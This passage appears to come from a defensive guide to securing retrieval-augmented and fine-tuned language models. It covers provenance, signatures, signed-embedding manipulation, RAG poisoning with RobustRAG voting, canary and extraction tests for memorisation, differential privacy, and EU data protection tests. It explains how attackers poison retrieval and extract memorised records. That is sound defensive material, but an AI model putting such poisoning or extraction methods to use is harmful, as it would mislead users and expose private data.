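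The next control is a record of each document's origin, the person or program that added it, and the date. The indexing program should write this record itself, because attackers can put any author or date in the text, and some planted texts include false dates to seem current. The program's own record proves when and by what route the document arrived, provided that nobody can edit the record later. After an attack, an administrator who finds one false document can use the record to look up everything else from the same source and every answer that used that document.

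The model's citations are a poor substitute for this record. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Google. Their products can show which documents an answer drew on, but the model generates these citations. No vendor offered cryptographic proof of where a collection's documents came from. A log should therefore record the document identifier supplied by the retriever. The same identifier can carry the origin label into later tool calls, as in CaMeL.

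### Hashes, signatures and altered vectors

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes even a single letter, the hash almost certainly changes. An organisation can store the hash of each approved document and compare it with the hash of the file it is about to index. A match shows that the file is identical to the approved one, as long as an attacker can't change the stored hash.

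A digital signature also links a document to its publisher. The publisher signs the document's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the text is true, because a dishonest employee with access to the key, or a thief who stole it, could sign a false price list.

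A signature can also be valid while the search index is wrong. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies small devices that work offline and receive their documents in signed packages. Computing embeddings on such a device is slow (about 29 minutes for 950 passages), so publishers often ship them with the text. An attacker inside the publisher can sign harmless text together with embeddings that make the search return the wrong passage for a given question, and a reviewer who reads the text will not detect the attack.

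The device could recompute some vectors and reject any that differ too much. It has to allow small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Retrieval compares the angles between vectors, and a smaller angle means a closer match. Suppose the right passage is 40 degrees from the question and the nearest wrong one is 43 degrees. If the check tolerates 5 degrees, the attacker can move the wrong passage's vector to 38 degrees, and it ranks first. In general, the attack works when

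θ_wrong − θ_right < α

where the θs are the two angles and α is the tolerance. Five degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.996, which sounds strict.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, of the company securagen.ai, found that these gaps are usually small. They based one tolerance on the ordinary differences between a full-precision embedding model and a compressed version. Of the questions for which the right passage would normally rank first, 98 to 100 per cent were open to the attack within that tolerance. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, an attack within the same tolerance cut the share of correct answers from 75 to 39 per cent.

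An organisation with an ordinary server can avoid the problem by discarding the publisher's vectors. The requirement could read, "The indexer computes every vector from the signed text." To test it, someone signs a package with deliberately wrong vectors and confirms that search results don't change. For devices too slow to compute the vectors at every update, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing compressed versions of the vectors and then storing the device's own version. The comparison accepted every honest vector in their samples, but the device still has to compute the vectors once.

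### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the specification. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) explains that the record, called a manifest, gives the file's origin, the edits made to it and who signed for each step. A checker confirms that the hash in the manifest matches the file and that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority the checker trusts. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the manifest can also name the AI model that produced or changed the file. The paper also describes a conformance programme that, in 2026, began testing whether different companies' tools work together.

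A valid manifest therefore proves more about a file's history than a plain signature does, though it still depends on the signers being honest. It is not evidence that the content is accurate. Anyone can remove a manifest, so its absence does not show whether a file is genuine.

Retrieval makes verification harder because the indexer extracts the text and cuts it into passages. The hash in the manifest covers the original file, so nobody can check it against a single passage. The indexer therefore has to check the manifest when the file arrives and store the result with every passage. Rejecting all files without a manifest would probably exclude most of an organisation's useful documents. A narrower rule is easier to defend, such as requiring credentials for photographs submitted as evidence for an insurance claim.

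### Access rights checked at retrieval

The controls described so far concern who wrote a document. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a retrieval system also has to check who may read it, or private data can leak even if the model is safe.

To prevent this, the indexer stores each document's access list with its passages, and the retriever considers only passages that the person asking may read. The retriever must filter passages before they reach the model, because a model given a salary file can reveal its contents even if instructed not to. The retriever should also use current permissions. If it relies on a copy from the day of indexing, an employee who has since changed departments can still search the old department's files.

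A tester can create a document that contains a made-up phrase, give one account permission to read it, and ask about it from a second account. The test passes only if the phrase is absent from the model's input, because the model might receive the phrase without mentioning it in its answer. The tester should then withdraw the first account's permission and ask again from that account.

The access check shows only that the asker had the right to read the passage, so a false passage can still pass it. The check can still limit poisoning. If a customer's uploads are visible only to that customer, a false document among them can't change anyone else's answers.

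### Limits on one source's influence

PoisonedRAG filled all five places in the model's input with texts from one attacker. A rule allowing only one passage per source would have left four places for others. But the rule ensures only that the passages come from different names, and an attacker can register five websites. It works best where new identities are hard to create, as with employees or licensed publishers.

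Even a single planted passage can mislead a model that reads all the passages together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model processes the passages separately. In the simplest version, the model answers the question once from each passage alone and a program counts the answers as votes, so a planted passage controls only one vote, whatever its content.

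Suppose someone asks whether the library closes early on Tuesday or Thursday, and the system retrieves ten passages, one of them planted to support Tuesday. The planted passage displaced a genuine one that would have ranked tenth. The other nine are genuine, though a few may be outdated or unhelpful.

| Votes from the nine honest passages | Lead | Result after the planted vote | Certain to be Thursday? |
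|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 7, Tuesday 2 | 5 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| Thursday 5, Tuesday 3, don't know 1 | 2 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| Thursday 5, Tuesday 4 | 1 | 5 to 5 | No |

The answer is guaranteed if its lead among the honest votes is greater than the number of planted passages. Xiang and colleagues call this guarantee a certificate. It holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With two planted passages out of ten, the lead among the eight honest votes must be at least three.

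Voting works poorly when answers are free text, because "Thursday" and "it shuts early on Thursdays" would count as different answers. For such answers, RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. Another version adds up each possible next word's probabilities across the separate runs.

Xiang and colleagues' method could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of short-answer questions when one of ten passages was planted. They tested it on 100 questions from each dataset with two small models that are now old, so a current model might do better. When there was no attack, the method reduced accuracy only slightly in most question-answering tests. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, and it isn't designed for questions that require combining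 facts from two passages.

A team can calculate the certificate only for test questions, because it needs to know the right answer and which passages are honest. The requirement is therefore a threshold for the test set: "On the agreed test set, at least 70 per cent of answers stay correct whatever any one retrieved passage contains." Unlike a success rate from simulated attacks, this figure doesn't depend on the testers' skill.

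The certificate counts passages, so an attacker with three passages among the ten gets three votes even if they all come from the same website. Combining RobustRAG with the rule of one passage per source extends the guarantee to cover one dishonest source, as long as the system can tell sources apart.

### Who can write to the collection

The choice of controls depends mostly on who can add or change a document.

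| Who can write | Main requirement | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | A second person approves each version, and the indexer accepts only files that match an approved hash | Change one word after approval; the indexer refuses the file | The reviewer misses a false statement, or helps to plant it |
| Customers | A customer's files can affect only that customer's answers | Upload a made-up phrase and ask about it from another customer's account; the phrase never reaches the model | A customer misleads an employee who uses the assistant to read their file |
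| Anyone on the web | Approved sites only, visible text only, one passage per publisher, and a certified threshold for one false passage | Place a false page on an approved test site and measure how many answers change | Several sites repeat the same falsehood, or a trusted site is wrong |

With a staff-only collection, the attacker is a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. Requiring a second person to approve documents makes sense here because the number of documents is manageable and each writer can be identified. The main drawback is the time approval takes, so an organisation might require it only for documents where an error would do real harm, such as those containing payment details or drug doses.

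No one can review every file that thousands of customers upload, so the operator has to keep each customer's files separate instead of approving them. This doesn't work when the product is meant to share what customers write, as with product reviews. Those collections need the same requirements as web content, although the operator can at least limit each account to one review.

The organisation doesn't control who writes web pages or how they later change. Signatures help little, since an attacker can sign their own page. The system shouldn't take any serious action based on a web page alone, even if many passages agree.

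Many collections have more than one kind of writer. The safest arrangement is a separate index for each kind, so that a search for company policy never returns web pages. If they share an index, the whole collection must meet the requirements for its least trusted writer. A small change can add a less trusted writer. For example, connecting a support mailbox to a staff-only index lets anyone with an email address write to it. The collection's owner should therefore have to approve every new route for adding documents.

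## Measuring memorisation of fine-tuning data and setting a threshold

Deleting a confidential document removes it from a search index but not from a model fine-tuned on it, so a company has to decide before release how much reproduction it will tolerate. The company can measure what the model has memorised by hiding made-up secrets in the training data or by prompting the model with the beginnings of real records. It can also train the model in a way that provably limits the influence of any one record.

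### The canary test

A canary is a made-up secret that a tester adds to the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used sentences such as "The random number is 281265017", with nine digits picked at random. The tester trains a model with the same settings as the real one, then checks whether the model assigns the inserted number a higher probability than numbers that were not in its training data. Random digits can't be inferred from the rest of the data, so a much higher probability must come from memorisation.

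To measure the preference, the tester sorts all possible numbers by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable first. The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(canary's rank)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a canary at the top of the list has an exposure of about 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has about 19.9. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list. If the model has memorised nothing, the canary is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, and its median exposure is 1.

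The same exposure can mean very different risks. At ten bits of exposure, an attacker needs about a million guesses to find a nine-digit number but only about ten to find a four-digit PIN. A requirement should therefore state the number of guesses as well as the exposure. A canary that the model has not memorised will still reach six bits by chance about once in 64 times, so one high reading among many canaries is weak evidence of memorisation.

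Carlini and colleagues inserted a nine-digit canary once into 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the data for several passes. The trained model ranked the canary as the most likely of the billion candidates. A casual user would not have found it, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. But a search that used the model's probabilities found it with about 100,000 queries. The attacker in this threat model can see those probabilities, so a developer can make the attack harder with a structural rule that the service returns only text.

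Google used the test on Smart Compose, which was trained on the emails of millions of users to suggest how to finish a sentence. The testers inserted canaries of five or seven random words between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. Rare canaries had negligible exposure, and even those inserted 10,000 times reached only 10 bits, too few for the search to recover them. These results helped Google decide how far to limit rare sequences and whether to add noise during training. Fine-tuning is usually riskier, because each record is a larger share of a small dataset and the model may see it many times.

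### Extraction from a prefix

To test real records, researchers split each one into a beginning, or prefix, and a continuation. They give the model the prefix and check whether it produces the continuation word for word. A common test uses a prefix of 50 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a continuation of 50.

Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. The output never varies, so one query decides whether the record counts as extracted. Many products instead pick tokens at random, weighted by probability, so an attacker can repeat a query and get a different answer. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that a greedy test can therefore miss a leak. In their example, greedy decoding with the model Pythia 12B reproduced the first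 36 tokens of a continuation, but the correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, and the output did not return to the correct text. With random sampling, the model produced the whole continuation in 16 per cent of queries, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

If one query produces a text with probability *q*, then *n* independent queries produce it at least once with probability

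1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each independent query has a probability *q* = 0.001 of extracting the text, the probability of extracting it at least once in *n* = 1,000 queries is 63 per cent. A tester who made only one query would almost certainly record the text as safe.

The tester can calculate *q* without running a thousand queries, by multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each token of the continuation. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, *q* is about 0.5 per cent. Greedy decoding would extract this text at the first attempt, while someone using random sampling would get it about once in 200 queries. A greedy test can therefore overstate the risk from casual users as well as understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

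Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails that were in the training data of the Pythia models. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them, but 9 per cent were extractable with enough queries. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.1 and 16 per cent. To check that the model wasn't producing the texts by chance, they tested emails from outside the training data. Even with 500,000 queries, the model was likely to produce only 0.3 per cent of these. The 10,000 emails were part of the models' original training, before any fine-tuning, but the calculation is the same for fine-tuning data.

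Hayes and colleagues let the developer choose the threshold and suggest basing it on how many queries an attacker can make. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day and its operator expects to detect an attack within 30 days, which gives an attacker with one account 30,000 queries. If the operator accepts a 1 per cent chance that the attacker extracts a particular record, *q* must be below about 0.01 ÷ 30,000, or one in three million. If the attacker has ten accounts, the limit on *q* must be ten times lower. Relaxing either the limit on *q* or the limit on queries therefore means rechecking the other.

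Exact matching misses leaks that contain small changes, such as a patient's notes reproduced with one comma changed, so some researchers also count close matches. Looking only for long matches can also miss a short secret, such as a diagnosis. *TRAP* (2026) describes a better test for this case, in which the model learns to diagnose from a case description labelled with a patient identifier. The tester then removes the description and asks for the diagnosis from the identifier alone, which the model can answer reliably only if it has memorised which patient has which disease.

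### Models fine-tuned on hospital records

The most direct evidence on medical text comes from a Yale hospital system. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 real inpatient records to suggest diagnoses. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of those records and counted how many outputs matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. These are the results for Llama-3-Instruct:

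| Length of prompt | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

Longer prompts produced more matches, so the result depends on how much of a record the attacker already knows. A stranger might know only a name and a date of birth, while a former employee might know the hospital's template and half the case. With a long prompt, the original model (middle column) matched 7 per cent of the records without having trained on them, probably because clinical notes contain many standard phrases. A tester who didn't compare the fine-tuned model with the original would count those matches as memorisation.

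Comparing with unseen patients serves the same purpose. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) examined models that predict the events in a patient's medical record. The models' predictions improved with longer context for patients both in and outside the training data, so accuracy alone could not show memorisation. The researchers also deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients. It recovered those patients' details almost perfectly and did no better than chance on other patients, which confirmed that the test could detect strong memorisation.

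Across 10,000 outputs, the Yale model reproduced 3,192 pieces of information that US law protects as identifying a patient: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers confirmed these against the original notes. They differ in how much harm they could do. An age is easy to guess, and the paper's example of a name is a doctor's signature on a report. But when the researchers read 200 of the overlapping outputs, they found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of substance abuse and family trauma.

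The model was trained on records with names and dates intact, to measure what it could leak. A hospital would normally remove these details before training, which should prevent many of the leaks but not all. The software that detects such details missed 30 in the same 200 outputs, and it does not look for other facts, such as an addiction, that might identify someone in a small town.

Stopping training early didn't solve the problem either. In the second model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth epoch (pass through the data). Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh epoch, when 7.5 per cent of outputs matched, and by the tenth the rate was 11.6 per cent. Carlini and colleagues had found the same pattern in much smaller models, where a canary was already more probable after one epoch. A requirement to stop when accuracy peaks avoids the later increase without reducing accuracy,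 but most of the memorisation has happened by then.

How a model is fine-tuned can affect memorisation more than the data does. Li and colleagues tested a published medical model, PMC-LLaMA, on the exam questions its developers had used for fine-tuning, and 18 per cent of its outputs matched. When they fine-tuned the same kind of model on the same questions, only 3 per cent did. They suspect that the original developers trained for too long. A supplier's assurance that a model used a certain dataset is therefore weak evidence of how much of the dataset the model can reproduce.

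### Repetition, model size and adapters

Many developers don't adjust all of a model's weights when they fine-tune it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights *W*₀ and train two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product the model adds to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + α*BA*

where α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical choice needs 131,072 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. With fewer numbers to adjust, the model may have less room to store individual records.

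Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, measured memorisation of real clinical notes. They mixed the notes into medical exam questions and included 30 per cent of the notes ten times to test the effect of repetition. They then fine-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, some with LoRA and some in full, and prompted each model with up to 500 tokens of a note. Notes that appeared ten times were much easier to extract than those that appeared once, and larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy on medical questions.

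The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B but smaller for Mistral 7B, although the two models are the same size. LoRA left some memorisation in every model. In the tests where one organisation held all the data, even the lowest memorisation rate was more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten epochs, repeating each paper up to 20 times. After full fine-tuning with 20 copies, more than half of the model's outputs were close paraphrases of a training text. With LoRA, almost none were, regardless of the number of copies or the size of the model. But their attacker collected 1,000 texts without giving the model a prefix, which tests accidental leaks fairly but is a weak test of extraction by someone who already knows the start of a record. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training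 Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found substantial memorisation after 20 epochs of LoRA training, so requiring LoRA can't replace measuring memorisation.

The choice of measurement also affects which training method looks safest. Wang and Li found almost no copying when they trained only the last layers of the model. They cite an earlier study that measured memorisation with exposure and membership inference, and found that training only the final layer caused the most. A developer comparing training methods should use the test closest to the attack in the threat model, and repeat it whenever the base model changes.

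### What changes a canary's exposure

Most fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a certain answer from a certain input, and a secret may be in one or both. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that where the secret appears matters more than how often it appears. They fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion parameters to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference that the model had to include in its answer. The reference also appeared in the customer's question in some runs and was blanked out there in others. They always hid the reference during the test. The highest possible exposure was 13.3 bits.

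| What the researchers varied | Median exposure in one case | Median exposure in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in the question | Visible, 64 appearances: below 1.2 | Blanked out, 16 appearances: 13.3 |
| Other canaries (4 appearances) | All appear equally often: 3.4 | Some appear more often: 13.3 |
| Timing, with steady learning (8 appearances) | First fifth of training: 3.7 | Last fifth: 13.3 |
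| Timing, with learning that slows down (8 appearances) | First fifth: 8.8 | Last fifth: 1.3 |

When the reference was visible, the model learned to copy it from the question, so it did not need to memorise it. When the reference was blanked out, the model could produce the right answer only by linking the reference to the customer. The same difference arises between products: a model trained to tidy up letters can copy each name from the draft, while one trained to answer "what is this customer's reference?" without a database has to store the answers.

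The other rows show how much a result can depend on details a tester might not record. Canaries that appeared four times looked nearly safe by themselves, but most reached the maximum when other canaries appeared more often. Later appearances left a stronger trace if the training adjustments stayed the same size, but a weaker one if the adjustments shrank towards the end, as they do in many training runs.

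Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low result under one test design isn't enough evidence of low risk under another. They recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and varying the timing and the mix of canaries. Canaries in the same training run influence each other, so if none of 300 is extractable, the tester can't treat them as 300 independent attempts. Several smaller runs with different canaries would be better evidence, although each run requires another round of training.

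A usable requirement must therefore describe the canaries: "Each canary has the format of a customer reference, is absent from the input, and appears as often as the most repeated real record." The last condition makes the test demanding enough to cover records that appear in many files.

### Removing duplicates

Repetition is the easiest of these causes to control before training starts. A hash detects identical files, but private data often contains near-copies. For example, a doctor may paste last month's notes into this month's and change two lines, or an email may reappear in every reply. Deduplication software therefore has to look for passages that records share as well as for whole copies.

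A structural requirement might be, "No passage of 50 tokens appears more than once in the training file, except for standard text on an approved list." The exception allows headings and disclaimers, which do no harm if the model recites them. To test the rule, a tester adds a second copy of a record with a different date and a few changed words, and confirms that the software removes the repeated passages.

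Each epoch also repeats the data, so a record that appears once in the file is used ten times in ten epochs. Limiting copies does little unless epochs are limited too. Deduplication doesn't protect a record that is unique. The nine-digit canary in the financial news appeared in only one place, and the model still ranked it first among a billion numbers.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Suppose *D* is a dataset, *D*′ is the same dataset with one record added or removed, and *A* is a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

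Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

*S* can be any outcome, such as "the model completes Anna's record correctly". The probability of that outcome with Anna's record in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. When ε is close to zero, her record makes almost no difference.

Delta allows a small chance that the main limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. For example, a procedure that published each record in full with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with a delta of 1 in 10,000, even with epsilon at zero. On a dataset of 10,000 records, it would publish one record on average.

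The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each step of ordinary training:

1. The program takes a random batch of records and calculates separately how each one would adjust the model's weights.
2. It clips the adjustments, which means shrinking any that exceed a fixed size.
3. It adds them together and adds random noise in proportion to that size.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy total.

Clipping limits the effect of any one record, however unusual, and the noise hides the effect that remains. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and gives the final epsilon for a chosen delta. More noise lowers epsilon but makes the model less accurate.

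Carlini and colleagues trained their small model this way with one nine-digit canary in the data:

| Epsilon | Error on unseen text | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |

The last exposure is above the maximum of 29.9 because the researchers estimated it from a fitted curve. The strictest setting removed the sign of memorisation but raised the error by 44 per cent. Training was also 10 to 100 times slower with their software. These results come from a tiny model on old software, so they don't predict how much error or training time would increase for a current one.

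### Choosing epsilon

Membership inference gives epsilon a practical meaning. Suppose an attacker examines the model and says whether Anna's record was in the training data. The true positive rate is the chance of a "yes" if it was, and the false positive rate is the chance of a "yes" if it wasn't. Taking "the attacker says yes" as the outcome *S* in the definition gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

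This holds for any attack, including those nobody has invented yet. With a negligible delta, the limits are:

| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate, if 1% of outsiders are wrongly accused | The same, if 0.01% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 30% |

Suppose a debt collector has fine-tuned a model on the files of 1,000 people in a town of 100,000. At an epsilon of 2, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the other 99,000 residents (990 people) can expect to identify at most 74 debtors, so at least 93 per cent of the accusations would be false. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee allows the attacker to identify nearly all 1,000.

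An epsilon of 8 can still protect a long random secret. If the model was not trained on the record, an attacker who makes 1,000 guesses at a nine-digit number has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Training on the record can multiply that chance by at most e⁸ (about 2,981), to 0.3 per cent, plus delta. For a four-digit PIN, 1,000 guesses succeed 10 per cent of the time even without the model, so the same epsilon guarantees nothing useful. A developer should therefore choose epsilon for the attack that matters. If the harm is in revealing that someone's record is in the data at all, and the developer will accept an attack with a true positive rate of 5 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, epsilon can be at most about 1.6.

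The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has ten letters in the dataset and the program protects each letter separately with an epsilon of 2, the limit for the patient is 20, which is practically no limit. To protect people, the program has to group each person's records, clip their combined effect and calculate epsilon for the group. NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, SP 800-226, treat epsilon and the protected unit together for this reason. A requirement of "epsilon below 2" is incomplete unless it also specifies whether the limit applies to each letter or each patient.

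Even isolating all the information about one person can be hard in text. A mother's file may describe her son's illness, and a colleague's email may mention it too. Bossy and colleagues cite several researchers who doubt that anyone can draw a clear boundary around a secret in ordinary language, and others who extracted personal details from models trained with differential privacy. The mathematical guarantee still holds in these cases, but it doesn't cover a fact that appears in many people's records. The developer has to find and remove such facts or accept the risk.

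### Measured and proven thresholds

The true risk may be higher than a measured threshold suggests, because the threshold reflects only the attacks that were tried. It is often much lower than a proven threshold, which limits what any attack can achieve. Carlini and colleagues found a large gap between the measured and proven results. With epsilon at a billion, the proof guaranteed nothing, yet the canary's exposure was only 2.8 bits.

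One canary in a small model is weak evidence that a little noise is enough and that the value of epsilon hardly matters, especially since later work has shown that exposure depends heavily on the design of the test. The twelve defences against prompt injection also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. A developer who relies on light noise should describe the result as a measurement and leave epsilon out of any claim about protection.

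Proofs can fail too, usually because the software doesn't do what the proof assumes. The program might clip the batch as a whole instead of each record, or a developer might choose the final settings by looking at private data without counting that in epsilon. A canary test can catch some of these errors, but passing one doesn't prove the software correct. If an attack identifies far more canaries than epsilon allows, and chance can't explain the excess, the implementation or the calculation is wrong.

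The choice between the two depends on the data and on who can query the model. For marketing copy the company has already published, deduplication and a simple extraction test may be enough. For health or debt records in a model open to the public, a proven limit per person is much easier to defend, provided the model is still accurate enough to be useful. If it isn't, the developer can keep the records out of the weights and use retrieval instead. Meeting either kind of threshold does not show that the model complies with European data protection or copyright law, which have their own tests.

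Developers of large models publish some memorisation measurements, but rarely the ones a customer needs. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 report covers recovery of inserted canaries, and that its Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reports cover exact and approximate recovery of sampled training passages. According to Hayes and colleagues, many release reports, including those for Gemini and Llama, rely on greedy decoding. A customer can't convert a greedy extraction rate into the chance of a leak after 30,000 queries, because the rate doesn't show how close the unextracted passages came to being extracted.

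These figures also cover only the developer's own training data, not the records a customer adds in fine-tuning, so the customer has to run the tests or require the supplier to run them. The contract should require the supplier to report the number of epochs, the prompt length, the number of queries and the results for comparable records outside the training data. If the supplier claims differential privacy, it should also have to report epsilon, delta and the protected unit.

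## European data protection and copyright tests for memorisation

If a company fine-tunes a model in Europe and the model memorises training data, the model may count as personal data about the people in the training records under data protection law, and as a copy of the training texts under copyright law. Regulators and courts disagree on both points, mostly because they disagree about whether model weights can contain a record at all.

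### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person but not anonymous information. A company that could show its model was anonymous could therefore run it without having to comply with the GDPR. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent use of the GDPR across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous.

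A model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to give out personal data from its training, for example by imitating one person's voice. For any other model to be anonymous, the likelihood that somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. The regulator has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else.

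This is a threat model in legal language, with some of its parts left blank:

| Part of the threat model | The EDPB's version | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Information about anyone in the training data, even if the model infers it inaccurately | Which facts would do most harm |
| Attacker | The company and other people, including some who were never meant to have access | Which of them to test against |
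| Capabilities | Depend on cost, time, technology and what else the person knows | The number of queries, and how much of a record the attacker already has |
| Path | Extraction from the model itself, or queries | Which attacks to run |
| Control objective | An insignificant likelihood "for any data subject" | The number |

The EDPB expects the company to write most of this down. Ideally, its records include the threat model behind its safeguards and reports of who tested the model, when and how. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it included. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. If the records don't support a claim of anonymity, the regulator can conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. An unsupported claim may therefore leave the company worse off than no claim at all.

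The phrase "for any data subject" requires a claim about every person, which testing a random sample can't support. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 50,000 patients' records, tests a random sample of 1,000 and extracts none. By the 3/*n* rule, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of its patients are exposed, which could still be almost 150 people. To cover every patient, the tester has to calculate the extraction probability for every record, or the developer has to train with differential privacy. The EDPB tells regulators to check whether the developer used such a technique.

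### Whether "insignificant" can be a number

The EDPB takes the word "insignificant" from two judgments of the EU Court of Justice but gives no figure for it. A developer might try to derive one from the probability *q* that a single query produces a given record. Suppose *q* is one in a million for the most exposed patient, and queries are independent.

| Person querying the model | Queries | Chance of obtaining the record |
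|---|---|---|
| Employee who happens to type the right opening words | 1 | 0.0001% |
| User with one account, for one day | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The same user, for 30 days | 30,000 | 3% |
| Attacker with 100 accounts, for 30 days | 3,000,000 | 95% |

The model is the same in every row, so *q* alone can't show whether the likelihood is insignificant. The attacker's knowledge also matters, as the longer prompts in the Yale hospital tests showed. Someone who steals the weights has no query limit, and the EDPB wants companies to consider such direct access.

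Differential privacy comes closest to an exception, because its limit holds for any number of queries and even if the attacker has stolen the weights. At an epsilon of 0.1 per patient and a negligible delta, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1 per cent of outsiders as being in the data can correctly identify at most 1.1 per cent of the patients who are in it. Few people would call that difference significant. But a model trained with that much noise may be useless, and at larger values of epsilon the protection again depends on what the attacker wants to learn, as the PIN example showed.

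Even with a specified attacker and query budget, someone has to judge whether a 3 per cent chance of extraction is insignificant when the record reveals, say, an addiction, because no calculation can settle that. The company can at least state its decision in the requirement: "For every patient, a former employee who knows the first 200 tokens of the record and makes 30,000 queries has less than a 1 per cent chance of extracting the next 50." A regulator who thinks 1 per cent is too high, or who expects the attacker to open ten accounts, can then object to that part of the claim.

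### CNIL's system tests

The French regulator, CNIL, published recommendations in July 2025 on how to work out whether the GDPR applies to a model. CNIL (2025) starts from the EDPB's view that it often does, because models memorise. According to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, a company whose model fails the anonymity test can build it into a system with robust measures against extraction, and the use of that system may then fall outside the GDPR. The provider must document its analysis and include the results of re-identification attacks on the system. CNIL also recommends giving users enough documentation to verify the claim that the GDPR does not apply.

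The tester therefore attacks the whole product, including its filters and query limits. This is a fair test of what a customer could do, but the results don't apply to someone who has copied the weights, because they can run the model without the filters. A company that takes this route therefore also needs a structural requirement, such as "Only the serving software's account can read the weights file."

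Companies could comply more easily if they all ran the same tests. CNIL's *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and two other partners to build a software library for testing the privacy of models. A customer could then compare two suppliers' results, although someone would still have to decide what result is good enough.

### The Hamburg authority's objection

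Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority published *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) as a contribution to the debate. According to IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?*, the paper argues that LLMs don't store personal data, so people's rights over their data can't apply to the model itself. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's reason that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals". The authority accepts that a chatbot may produce personal data, but attributes this to the system around the model. The Danish authority also holds that LLMs contain no personal data, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues the opposite.

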